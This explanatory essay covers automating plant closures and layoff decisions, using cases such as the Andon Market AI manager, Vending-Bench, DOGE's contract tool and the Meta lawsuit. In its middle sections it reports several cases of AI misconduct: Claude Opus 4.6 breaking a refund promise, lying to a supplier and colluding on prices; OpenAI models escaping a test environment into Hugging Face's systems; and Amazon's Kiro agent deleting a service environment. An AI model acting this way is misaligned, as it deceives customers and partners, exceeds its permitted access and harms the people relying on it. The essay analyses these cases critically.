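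A model can still rank the options correctly if it underestimates them all by the same proportion, but these errors were much less even. GAO found that 14 of the 182 recommendations accounted for $10.2 billion of the $14.1 billion increase, an average of about $730 million each, compared with $23 million for each of the others. Some of the 14 were very large projects, but errors this uneven can change which site looks cheapest. In the three-plant example, closing C beats closing B by $6 million a year. That advantage is worth about $75 million today at 5% interest over 20 years, and one forgotten building could cost that much.

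Part of the disappointment may come from the act of choosing the option that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect. Suppose three plans are equally good, and the estimate of each plan's savings contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of $10 million. The plan that looks best will usually have an error in its favour, and on average it will look about $8.5 million better than it is. With 100 such plans, the figure is about $25 million. Real plans share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller, but a plan chosen by a solver from billions of combinations is still likely to fall short of its estimate. A firm can correct for this by marking down the estimates it trusts least.

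Even the audited savings depend on a guess about what the bases would have cost if they had stayed open. GAO's *Military Base Closures*, which covers the earlier rounds, reports $28.9 billion in net savings up to 2003 but calls the estimates imprecise. The estimates also left out some costs, such as $1.9 billion that federal agencies had spent, partly to help communities redevelop. The audits concern closure decisions and cover far more money than any factory case, but they don't compare COBRA with unaided judgement, so they don't show whether officials working without it would have forgotten the same buildings.

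### An AI manager and a late employee

Newer evidence comes from AI agents that run small businesses, though it concerns much smaller decisions. The fullest record is from Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI called Luna manages staff employed by Andon Labs. The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. In the summer of 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person.

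The worker was fired for lateness, not laid off. The case is closer to the selection decision than to the closure decision, because the software was judging one person's record. TIME covered it in Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), published the same day as Andon Labs' own account, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire".

Luna had written a staff handbook six days before it hired the worker. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report, the handbook set a formal warning for three unannounced late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for any more. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late, but Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.

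Eventually an Andon Labs employee prompted Luna to look for its own rules. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) retells what TIME found in the shop's logs. Luna reread the handbook and recommended a formal warning. The Andon Labs employee replied that several conversations about lateness had already happened offline, mentioned other problems, and wrote, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Luna then recommended dismissal. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted that this was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted. People at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

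It is hard to credit or blame Luna for this decision, because a person supplied the reminder, the missing facts and a strong hint about the answer. Andon Labs replayed the case on seven leading AI models and reported that most would have done the same. But if the replays included the hint, the result mainly shows that models follow hints. A more useful test would run the same records with a neutral question, and again with one that hinted at keeping the worker.

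Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner, and another employee agreed. Luna didn't become stricter afterwards. In July a worker warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on a newer model, logged this as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

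Luna made stranger mistakes in other tasks. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email everyone to ask who could come in. When two psychiatry researchers visited in June, Luna was offline and the worker on duty had no authority to take payment. The researchers spent two weeks emailing to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

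The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. Petersson blames this partly on Luna's management and business decisions, but the $38,814 loss is close to five months' rent at the $7,500 a month that Andon Labs agreed to pay. New shops often lose money, and there was no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with, so the balance alone can't show that Luna did worse than a person would have.

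Andon Labs also gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, thinks the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the company. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company called the dismissal "a single event". But many of the details embarrass a company that wants to show AI can manage people, which makes them easier to believe.

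The agents seem to be improving. Anthropic has described how the vending machine it set up with Andon Labs lost money at first, and how its AI manager claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared after the manager got a better model and better tools. The Next Web notes that Anthropic still found the agents naive about contracts and impostors. That weakness matters for closures, because every plant manager would have a reason to mislead a system choosing which plant to shut.

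### Simulated companies

Simulations avoid the selective-labels problem, since a researcher can simulate the same company twice with different decisions. But someone has to write the rules of the simulated world, and a system that does well in it may have learned only those rules.

In an early and much-quoted experiment, researchers linked to the University of Cambridge asked 344 people to run a simulated car company (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024, *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*). Most were students, and some were senior executives at a South Asian bank. The players set prices, designed cars and tried to raise the company's value without being fired by a virtual board. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the best human players on almost every measure. But it performed badly after sudden shocks, such as a Covid-style collapse in demand, and the board fired it sooner than the best students,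 who had kept more room to change course.

The result comes from older models, and developers have released many stronger ones since. The test also didn't cover closures or layoffs directly. The weakness would still be serious in a closure, which a firm can seldom undo when demand returns.

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test from Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for months. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and must find suppliers, order stock and set prices. In the first version, the best model finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for a person who tried it once. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. In one, the model misread its deliveries, decided that the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI as a crime.

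A harder second version covers a simulated year. The best average balance on it rose from about $5,500 in November 2025 to about $8,000 in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead. That is about an eighth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn. Both Claude models that Andon Labs has named in connection with Luna's staff decisions are newer than Opus 4.6, so these scores are already out of date.

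The way Opus 4.6 made its money is more troubling than the gap. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the results after Andon Labs told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. The model promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to send it. It falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In a version where several models compete, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices and sent them to expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself.

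If a firm used such an agent to plan a closure, the agent might promise transfers that it did not plan to arrange. But the instruction was extreme, and the model appeared to have detected that the world was simulated. Luna, another Claude-based agent told to make a profit, told a worker who was running late not to stress. An agent's behaviour in a simulation is evidently a poor guide to how a related agent will treat employees in a real shop.

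In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (2025), Doshi, Bell and colleagues had language models and human experts rank business plans in two studies of 60 plans each. Single evaluations by the models were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many evaluations, the rankings resembled the experts'. This is encouraging for a firm that wants a cheap second opinion, though the experts may have been wrong too. No one seems to have published a test in which a language model chose which real plants to close or which real jobs to cut and researchers then tracked the results.

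### Contracts marked for cancellation

In early 2025 a US government cost-cutting team known as DOGE used a language model to decide which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The department runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. Roberts, Coleman and Umansky obtained the program's code and results for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and described them in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). Cancelling a contract resembles a closure, because officials stop an activity that other people depend on in order to save money.

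Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote the program quickly and had no background in health care or government contracts. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. To save effort, it gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each document, which often left out most of the contract. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

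The model's instructions were to keep contracts that directly supported patients and to mark work that the department's own staff could do, but they didn't explain how to determine what the staff could do. By the time ProPublica published its report, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used to develop better cancer treatments. Lavingia said people were meant to check every result and that he would never advise anyone simply to follow his code. The department also said its staff reviewed the contracts, so the tool may not have caused every cancellation.

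### Which mistakes a better model would fix

A stronger model would probably not have misread $35,000 as $34 million, and it would have had room for the whole contract. Luna's lost handbook is a similar failure of capability. Developers are working hard to improve agents' memory and their performance on long tasks, so a firm that rejects automation only because today's agents forget things may have to reconsider within a year or two.

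Missing information is harder to fix. Luna had no access to offline conversations, and COBRA couldn't include a building that nobody had yet asked for. A better system might have added a margin because such projects usually cost more than planned. That would have made the total more accurate, but the system still couldn't have identified which of the 182 recommendations needed the largest margins. People also keep some information to themselves, such as a plant manager's honest view of her plant's sales. The system could check her forecast against electricity bills or past orders, but it would first have to treat the forecast as doubtful.

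If the objective is wrong, a more capable system can make the outcome worse. In the version of the three-plant example where every closure does $25 million of harm a year, the best choice is to close nothing. A weak system that forecasts demand 5% too high would keep all three plants open, because it would mistakenly conclude that it needs them. A better system would forecast demand correctly and close C, so the firm would gain $20 million and other people would lose $25 million.

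The Vending-Bench results suggest that this problem isn't only theoretical, since the highest-scoring model was also the one that cheated its customers and rivals. Petersson told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and to follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Luna's lenience, which is a weakness to the owner but protects workers, may therefore be temporary.

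### A trial that could settle the matter

A firm could run a fair trial of the selection decision without dismissing anyone. In a year with no layoffs planned, the system and the managers would each predict every worker's performance over the next two years. Someone outside the firm would keep the predictions sealed, so that no manager treated a worker differently because of a low score. Because the firm would dismiss nobody, it would see nearly every outcome, which would almost eliminate the selective-labels problem. The firm would have to choose its measure of performance carefully, since managers' ratings would favour their own predictions.

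To find out whether a system would decide closures better, many firms would have to run the kind of shadow test that Petersson recommends, in which managers and the system each forecast demand, costs and the one-off expense of closure for every plant. Within a few years, results at the plants that stay open would show whose forecasts were more accurate. If the system did no better on those plants, firms would have little reason to trust its forecasts for the plants that closed. A third set of forecasts, from managers who can see the system's figures, would show whether the system needs to replace managers or can simply advise them.

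Testing systems on past decisions would be quicker. A site-choice model, for example, could redo the 2005 base closure decisions using the data officials had then. Language models are harder to test this way because their training data may include accounts of what happened afterwards, such as the audit.

To find out whether the system also picks the right plant to close, firms would need something like the random assignment of judges in New York. When the managers and the system chose different plants and the estimated costs were close, the firm could draw lots to choose between them. An independent body would track the firm's costs and the earnings of the workers at both plants for at least five years. If each firm closed five plants a decade and its managers disagreed with the system about one of them, 300 firms would produce about 300 disputed cases in ten years.

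Workers might reasonably refuse to lose their jobs in a lottery, even one between two plans that executives considered about equally good. Firms could make the lottery fairer by paying everyone at the closed plant all their lost earnings. In the earlier example of a plant with 1,000 workers, that would cost the firm $70 million even when unemployment is low.

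## Who is responsible when a system decides

Even a system that decides better than managers on average will sometimes close the wrong plant. It might close one because it forecast falling demand, and then demand might rise the next year. The people who worked there could fairly ask whose fault this was, why the firm did it and who will make up their lost wages. These questions about blame, explanation and payment can have different answers. A firm may owe compensation even if nobody in it did anything wrong, and a new chief executive can explain a closure that her predecessor ordered. Philosophers writing about AI have mostly discussed blame, and courts deal mainly with payment.

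### The argument that nobody is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the standard argument for a responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It concerns machines that keep learning after people start to use them, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for a result only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to bring about a different result.
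2. A learning system forms its own rules from data, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control what it does.
3. For some of the system's actions, therefore, no person is responsible.
4. The system isn't responsible either, because a machine can't deserve blame.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

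The claim about unpredictable rules is false of an ordinary site-choice model, because the model doesn't learn and anyone with its inputs can work out in advance which plant it will choose. The claim is more plausible for AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that no human directed each step, but he thinks it is a mistake to say that the models "went rogue". OpenAI had told them to attempt advanced attacks, made them less likely to refuse, and relied on barriers that failed.

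In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's conclusion. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring set out the reasoning behind this kind of reply in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (2023), which is that whoever decided to use the system is at least partly responsible for what it does. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink. Similarly, we can trace responsibility for a bad closure to whoever chose the system's objective and put it in charge.

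The comparison is not quite fair, because the driver did something wrong before the crash. If an executive tested a system for years and found that it made better decisions than her managers, she did nothing wrong by using it, so she is not at fault even though the decision traces back to her. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp can accept this, because they think that in such cases either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless, and that neither possibility leaves a gap in responsibility. Doctors already know of blameless harm, since a patient may react badly to a drug that the doctor had every reason to prescribe.

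A responsibility gap is less likely to arise in factory closures than in most of the examples in this debate, such as a self-driving car hitting someone, which nobody wanted or expected. Executives who tell a system to cut costs by closing a plant know that hundreds of people will lose their jobs, even if they don't know which people, so they can't call that harm an accident. A gap might still arise if the system picked the wrong plant for reasons nobody could have foreseen, or if a system choosing which workers to dismiss had learned to rate one group lower without anyone asking it to.

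In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and they think it is a mistake to look for only one. The table applies the four gaps to closures.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The system misjudges demand in a way nobody could have foreseen |
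| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in the decision | The chief executive can't say why the system chose plant C |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A ministry closes a state-owned plant and can't give parliament its reasons |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | Engineers think managers are checking the forecast, and managers think engineers are |

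Each of the four gaps needs its own remedy. Software that explains its results might help the chief executive and the ministry, but it wouldn't make anyone more blameworthy. The engineers and managers need clear duties and some training. Paying the workers closes none of the gaps, though it may be what the workers need most. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want people to keep "meaningful human control" over such systems. This requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to people, and at least one person to understand both the system and her own responsibility for it.

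### Sparing the executive

John Danaher thinks a responsibility gap can be good. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) he discusses choices in which two obligations conflict and someone has to sacrifice one. Whoever makes such a choice may doubt herself for years, even if nobody could have chosen better. She can hand the choice to a colleague, but then the colleague has to live with it. Danaher suggests that machines allow "a form of delegation with reduced moral and psychological costs".

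Mainz and colleagues make a broader argument, which doesn't depend on a dilemma or on anyone feeling bad. They claim that being responsible for a wrong makes a person's life go worse. Part of this comes from punishment and guilt, but they think some of it would remain even if nobody found out. They ask the reader to imagine being the parent of Anna, who is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One attacked the other, and nobody will ever learn which. A parent would still hope that Anna wasn't the attacker. A government choosing between officials and a system that make equally many mistakes therefore has some reason to choose the system, because then no official will have wronged anyone.

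One objection is that automation also takes away the chance to be responsible for doing right. Mainz and colleagues reply that doing wrong matters more. Suppose a recruiter gains 10 points for every correct decision and loses 10 for every wrong one. She scores 20 if she judges two applicants correctly, and also if she judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. Most people would much rather be the recruiter who made only two decisions, so a wrong decision should lose more points than a correct one gains.

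Danaher's argument applies only to closures that involve a tragic choice, as when a firm will fail unless it closes B or C. A profitable firm that closes C to raise its profits doesn't face such a choice, because it could keep the plant open or pay the workers for what they lose. The argument of Mainz and colleagues would apply to both firms, but they claim only that there is a reason to welcome a responsibility gap, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

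Relieving an executive of the burden of closing a plant will often hurt the workers, because that burden may be what makes her look for an alternative. For example, she might see a one-in-ten chance of finding a buyer who would keep the plant open, and the search might take effort she values at $20,000. If she would give $500,000 not to be the person who closed the plant, the search is worth $50,000 to her and she makes it. If a system takes over the decision and relieves her of four-fifths of the burden, the search is worth only $10,000 to her and she doesn't make it. In the earlier example of a plant with 1,000 workers, closure cost them $70 million even when unemployment was low, so a one-in-ten chance of avoiding it was worth about $7 million to them.

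Managers with less to fear from shareholders closed fewer plants, which is some evidence that this burden affects what managers do. But a burden on one executive is an unreliable way to protect a thousand workers, because she may find it easier to close a plant where she knows nobody than to look for a buyer. A firm could instead pay someone to search for buyers before every closure, or make the system do it. The executive's discomfort would then matter much less as a protection, and sparing her would be a small but real benefit. Otherwise, the benefit to her seems trivial next to what the workers stand to lose.

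### Blame that falls on the wrong person

When an automated decision goes wrong, the firm may end up blaming someone junior. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what the system did.

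One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, suddenly had to do it with unreliable readings and made serious mistakes. Elish thinks public discussion focused on those mistakes and too little on the automation that helped cause them.

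Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply her idea to an Amazon outage of December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, had to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' costs. It deleted the service's whole working environment to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have stopped the agent in time.

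Amazon's explanation has some merit, since tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion. But the company had a rule that two people must approve such changes and had never extended it to AI agents. That was a company decision about how to run its systems, and one engineer could hardly take responsibility for it.

In an automated closure, the most likely crumple zone is the analyst who enters the figures. In the three-plant example, a 5% error in the demand forecast changed the result. If an executive ordered the closure without asking how sensitive it was to the forecast, she would bear most of the fault, but the analyst's mistake would be much easier to point to. In a selection decision, the crumple zone might be a human resources officer who had an afternoon to approve 400 names. Medsker and Virmani warn that a firm can use a compulsory check like this as a legal shield, because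 it gives the firm a defence and a person to blame.

### What happens when people delegate

Experiments support the worry that people delegate to escape blame, even when they delegate to another person rather than a machine. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put players in groups of four and let one of them choose how to divide 20 points. The fair division gave everyone 5, while the unfair one gave 9 each to the chooser and a second player and 1 each to the other two. The chooser could also leave the decision to the second player. When the second player picked the unfair division, the losers aimed most of their punishment at that player and largely spared the person who had delegated.

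*Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which people could delegate a task that might harm others to either a person or a machine. Decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine. Executives would therefore have a reason to automate their most unpopular decisions, even if the software was no better at making them.

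However, *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), by Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel, found that people deciding how to divide money felt no less responsible or guilty when they shared the decision with a computer than when they shared it with another person. The difference in how selfishly they behaved was small and not statistically significant. But these people still made part of the decision themselves, while Feier and colleagues studied people who could hand it over.

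The largest set of experiments is about what people ask a machine to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues report 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a program report it for them.

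| How participants reported the die roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | about 95% |
| Gave a program exact rules for what to report | about 75% |
| Set a program's goal, from "accuracy" to "profit" | 12% to 16% |

To cheat with exact rules, a participant had to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". If she set a goal instead, she only had to move a dial towards profit, and could tell herself that she had never asked the program to lie. In further studies, participants wrote instructions for people and for AI models. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out completely dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions made the models less likely to comply but usually didn't stop them.

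All these experiments involved strangers and small sums, and none covered closures or dismissals. An executive also has lawyers, colleagues and a reputation to think about. But the result with the dial is worrying, because firms would usually give a closure system a broad goal such as lower costs. An executive who would never write "close the plant where workers will find it hardest to get new jobs" might accept the same result from a system she had told only to save money.

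### The Meta lawsuit

Choosing whom to dismiss raises the same problem. Software that picks out a firm's least productive employees can select people who took parental leave, without the firm ever writing down that it wants to dismiss them. Twenty-six employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allege that its software had a similar effect.

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, and on 20 May it notified those affected. Twenty-six employees sued anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* that all of them had taken legally protected leave and had asked for or received an adjustment for a disability. About half had taken leave because of a pregnancy or to care for family.

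The employees allege that Meta used several AI systems to score and rank people for dismissal. Daniel Wiessner of Reuters reports that they named an AI assistant called Metamate, a "second brain" that tracked people's messages and documents, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browsing history. They say Meta also counted how much people used AI tools, and kept doing all this while employees were on leave. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), they deny that the dismissal list came from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

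A score can penalise leave even if the software has no record of who took it, because, as the law firm Holland & Hart explains, an absence can lower the figures that go into the score. In this invented example, the system ranks two workers by their output for the year.

| Worker | Months at work | Output per month at work | Output for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took four months' leave | 8 | 10 | 80 |
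| Took no leave | 12 | 8 | 96 |

The worker who took leave is the more productive of the two while at work, but the system ranks her lower. Dividing output by months worked would correct this. A score based on how much someone uses AI tools would be harder to correct, because a person returning from leave may need weeks to learn tools that her colleagues already know.

Meta denies the allegations. Its spokesperson said that "workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI." *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) reports that in court the company relied on a human resources director's statement that "human business leaders" had made the decisions using "documented, neutral criteria". That statement does not fully rule out the employees' account, because a person can make the final decision using a list that software has ranked, and a criterion that looks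 neutral can still penalize someone for taking leave. But Meta's lawyers also denied that it had used AI for the dismissals, and by late August no court had found that it had.

The employees wanted the judge, William Orrick, to stop Meta from completing their dismissals while they pursued their claims in arbitration, a private process that their contracts required. On 17 July he refused to issue an emergency order. He found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", meaning that their case deserved serious consideration but could still fail. They couldn't show that Meta had used AI, he wrote, because they "were not in the rooms where it happened." He also found that an arbitrator could later award them money for lost pay, shares and health insurance.

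Orrick treated the loss of a work visa differently. Four of the employees would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes his view that this harm was likely irreparable and might justify an order. Without deciding who was to blame, he told Meta to explain how and why it had chosen those four people.

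At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the evidence so far had not persuaded him that the employees were likely to win. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that Orrick was unlikely to grant a longer-lasting order and thought the claims, including the employees' request for an independent audit of the layoffs, were better suited to arbitration. No court or arbitrator seems to have published a finding since then on whether Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off.

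Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer quoted by Black, expects arbitrators to settle all these claims confidentially, so the public may never learn the outcomes, and even a win would do little for workers elsewhere. According to a Reuters analysis on Euronext's website, arbitration is one reason a widely predicted wave of such lawsuits hasn't arrived. Another is that employees seldom know how their employer uses AI. Kleinberg and his colleagues had argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove, but only if firms kept records and handed them over. The Meta employees had to argue for emergency relief before anyone had given them those records.

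The case concerns only the choice of whom to lay off. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* reports, citing Reuters, that executives considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, later dropped or postponed a second round planned for November. If that is right, people decided how many jobs to cut, though software may have helped choose who would lose them.

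### Why the employer usually has to pay

If an arbitrator found that Meta's software had chosen people unlawfully, the company couldn't escape liability by blaming it. A system isn't a legal person, has no money and can't be a defendant, so the law treats what it does as something the firm did.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family, and the airline then refused him the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812, as Medsker and Virmani describe. They add that the facts favoured him, because one wrong answer had caused one person a clear loss. A worker who lost her job after five systems had each contributed to a score would find it much harder to prove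 the cause.

Under American employment law, a firm can be liable even when nobody in it meant any harm. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it falls much more heavily on a protected group and the job doesn't require it. The Meta employees rely partly on this doctrine, arguing that a score which penalises leave hurts women more because women take more of it. The law on family and medical leave also forbids employers from counting protected leave against someone. In cases like these, a worker can win compensation without proving that a particular person was to blame.

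Claims that depend on intent are harder to bring when software makes the decision. A worker whose manager dismisses her because she is pregnant can sue over the manager's motive, but if software does it through a pattern in the data, there may be no motive to find, and she has to rely on disparate impact. Ortutay and Olson report that the Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Workers can still bring them without an agency's help, but this will be hardest for those with the least money.

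The company that sold the software may have to pay as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants aged 40 and over claim that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. The judge did not decide whether any discrimination had taken place. The case concerns hiring, but the same theory could apply to software that ranks people for dismissal.

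DeBardeleben sees a limit to what liability can do. The fear of losing her career can stop a human manager from breaking a rule. An AI system has no career to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit can influence it only if the firm turns that threat into restrictions on what the system may do. Otherwise liability takes effect only after the harm. That delay is a serious problem for closures, because a court can award back pay years later but can't easily restart a plant whose machines the firm has sold.

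Liability also covers only legal wrongs. In most of the United States, a firm may close a plant for almost any business reason once it has given the required notice. Its workers then have no claim for their lost earnings, whether a manager or a system made the choice. In Europe, Directive 98/59 requires the firm to consult its workers first, but the firm can still close the plant. The largest losses from closures therefore go uncompensated because firms may legally cause them, and establishing who was to blame would not change that.

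In 2026, a court in Hangzhou, China, ruled on a case in which an employer had dismissed a worker because AI could do the job. According to press accounts, the court held that adopting AI is a business choice and not a legal ground for dismissal. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if there is a major change in the circumstances on which both sides had relied and they can't agree on new terms. Such changes are usually events outside the employer's control, and the court did not count the employer's own decision to adopt AI as one.

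This resembles the reply to Matthias, since the firm can't point to a machine that it chose to introduce. The ruling could be expensive for employers because Chinese law doubles severance pay when a dismissal was unlawful. Severance is normally one month's wages for each year of service, so someone with six years' service and a wage of 10,000 yuan a month would get 120,000 yuan instead of 60,000.

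The ruling deals with why the job disappeared, not who chose the worker, and it would not necessarily stop a closure. A separate article of the same law allows layoffs of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce for reasons that include major technological change. The employer must first explain the situation to the union or the staff and report its plan to the authorities. A firm that replaced a whole factory's workforce would therefore have a legal route that the employer in Hangzhou did not have.

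### Can a board leave a closure to software?

Company law gives directors the final authority over a business. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, the board must manage the company or direct those who do, and every director must be a human being. Boards can still delegate a great deal, and they routinely let executives decide which plants to close. An informed decision to delegate counts as a business judgement like any other. But Delaware courts do not allow a board to give up its central duties altogether.

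No court seems to have decided how these rules apply to software that closes factories. A board could probably let executives follow a site-choice model if the directors understood its objective, set limits on its use and kept checking how it performed. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. That protection easily covers a report that an executive prepared with software, but it is less clear that it covers a report produced by software alone, because the law refers to a person's expertise.

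Directors who approve a decision without understanding it take a bigger risk. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board had agreed to sell its company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk, without reading the terms. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. A board that approved a closure only because a system recommended it would be open to the same criticism. The directors might not have to pay damages, though, because in 1986 Delaware began to let companies excuse directors from paying them for carelessness, and most large companies now do.

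British law is similar. Directors must exercise independent judgement, and in a 1999 case that followed the collapse of Barings Bank, the High Court held that directors who delegate still have to supervise. Directors must also consider the interests of employees and the effect on the community. A model that only minimises the firm's costs leaves these out. But directors owe this duty to the company, so even when they are clearly responsible for a closure, they answer mostly to the firm and its owners, and a displaced worker can't sue them for ignoring the duty.

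These rules also weaken the bargaining tactic of announcing that software picks which plants close and nobody can override it. A board that resolved to follow the software could repeal that resolution a month later, and the union would know this.

Some organisations say they have put a machine on their board. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL would vote on its investments, though the program was not legally a director. In October 2025 news outlets reported that Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the Kazakh state's stakes in railway, oil and uranium companies, had given an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. Such a fund has real influence over closures because its companies employ people in towns with few other large employers.

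A single vote gives a system limited power. On a board of eight people and one system, with a simple majority deciding, the system's vote changes the result only when the people split four to four. If it votes to close a plant, the closure passes five to four. The four directors who voted the same way can't say the system did it, since they chose that result too and the motion would have failed without them.

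## Whether human review changes the outcome

A common compromise is human review, in which the system recommends a decision and a person with the power to change it checks it before it takes effect. This gives workers someone who can answer for the decision, but it protects them only if the reviewer sometimes changes the result, and for good reasons.

To change the outcome, a human reviewer needs time. A human resources officer who has an afternoon to approve 400 names can spend about 36 seconds on each. She also needs information that the system lacked, or she can only repeat its calculation, and she needs the authority to strike a name off the list. Disagreeing with the system also mustn't be much more trouble than agreeing. Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings fails on this point because it makes agreeing much easier for the referee. A person in the process can also push towards a dismissal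 instead of slowing it down, as happened at Andon Market when someone asked the software a leading question.

Nearly all the laws and studies on human review concern decisions about individuals, so they are mainly relevant to the selection decision.

### How often managers skip the check

ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports the widely repeated figure that 43% of managers had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. It reports that 17% had done so often or all the time. The polling company Pollfish ran the survey online in July 2026 among 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. All of them already used AI to help make decisions about their own staff, so the results don't show how common this is among managers in general. ResumeTemplates.com commissioned the survey and offers CV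 templates to job seekers, so alarming news about layoffs is good for its business.

News outlets have also confused what the 43% is a share of. IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms* (2026) reports it as a share of the managers who use AI in layoff decisions, but the survey's own page appears to report it as a share of all 1,000 respondents. If so, since only 59% of respondents use AI for layoffs, nearly three-quarters of those who do have let it make a layoff decision alone. That is hard to believe of large companies, where lawyers usually review layoff lists. Some managers may have meant only that they accepted a ranking without redoing it.

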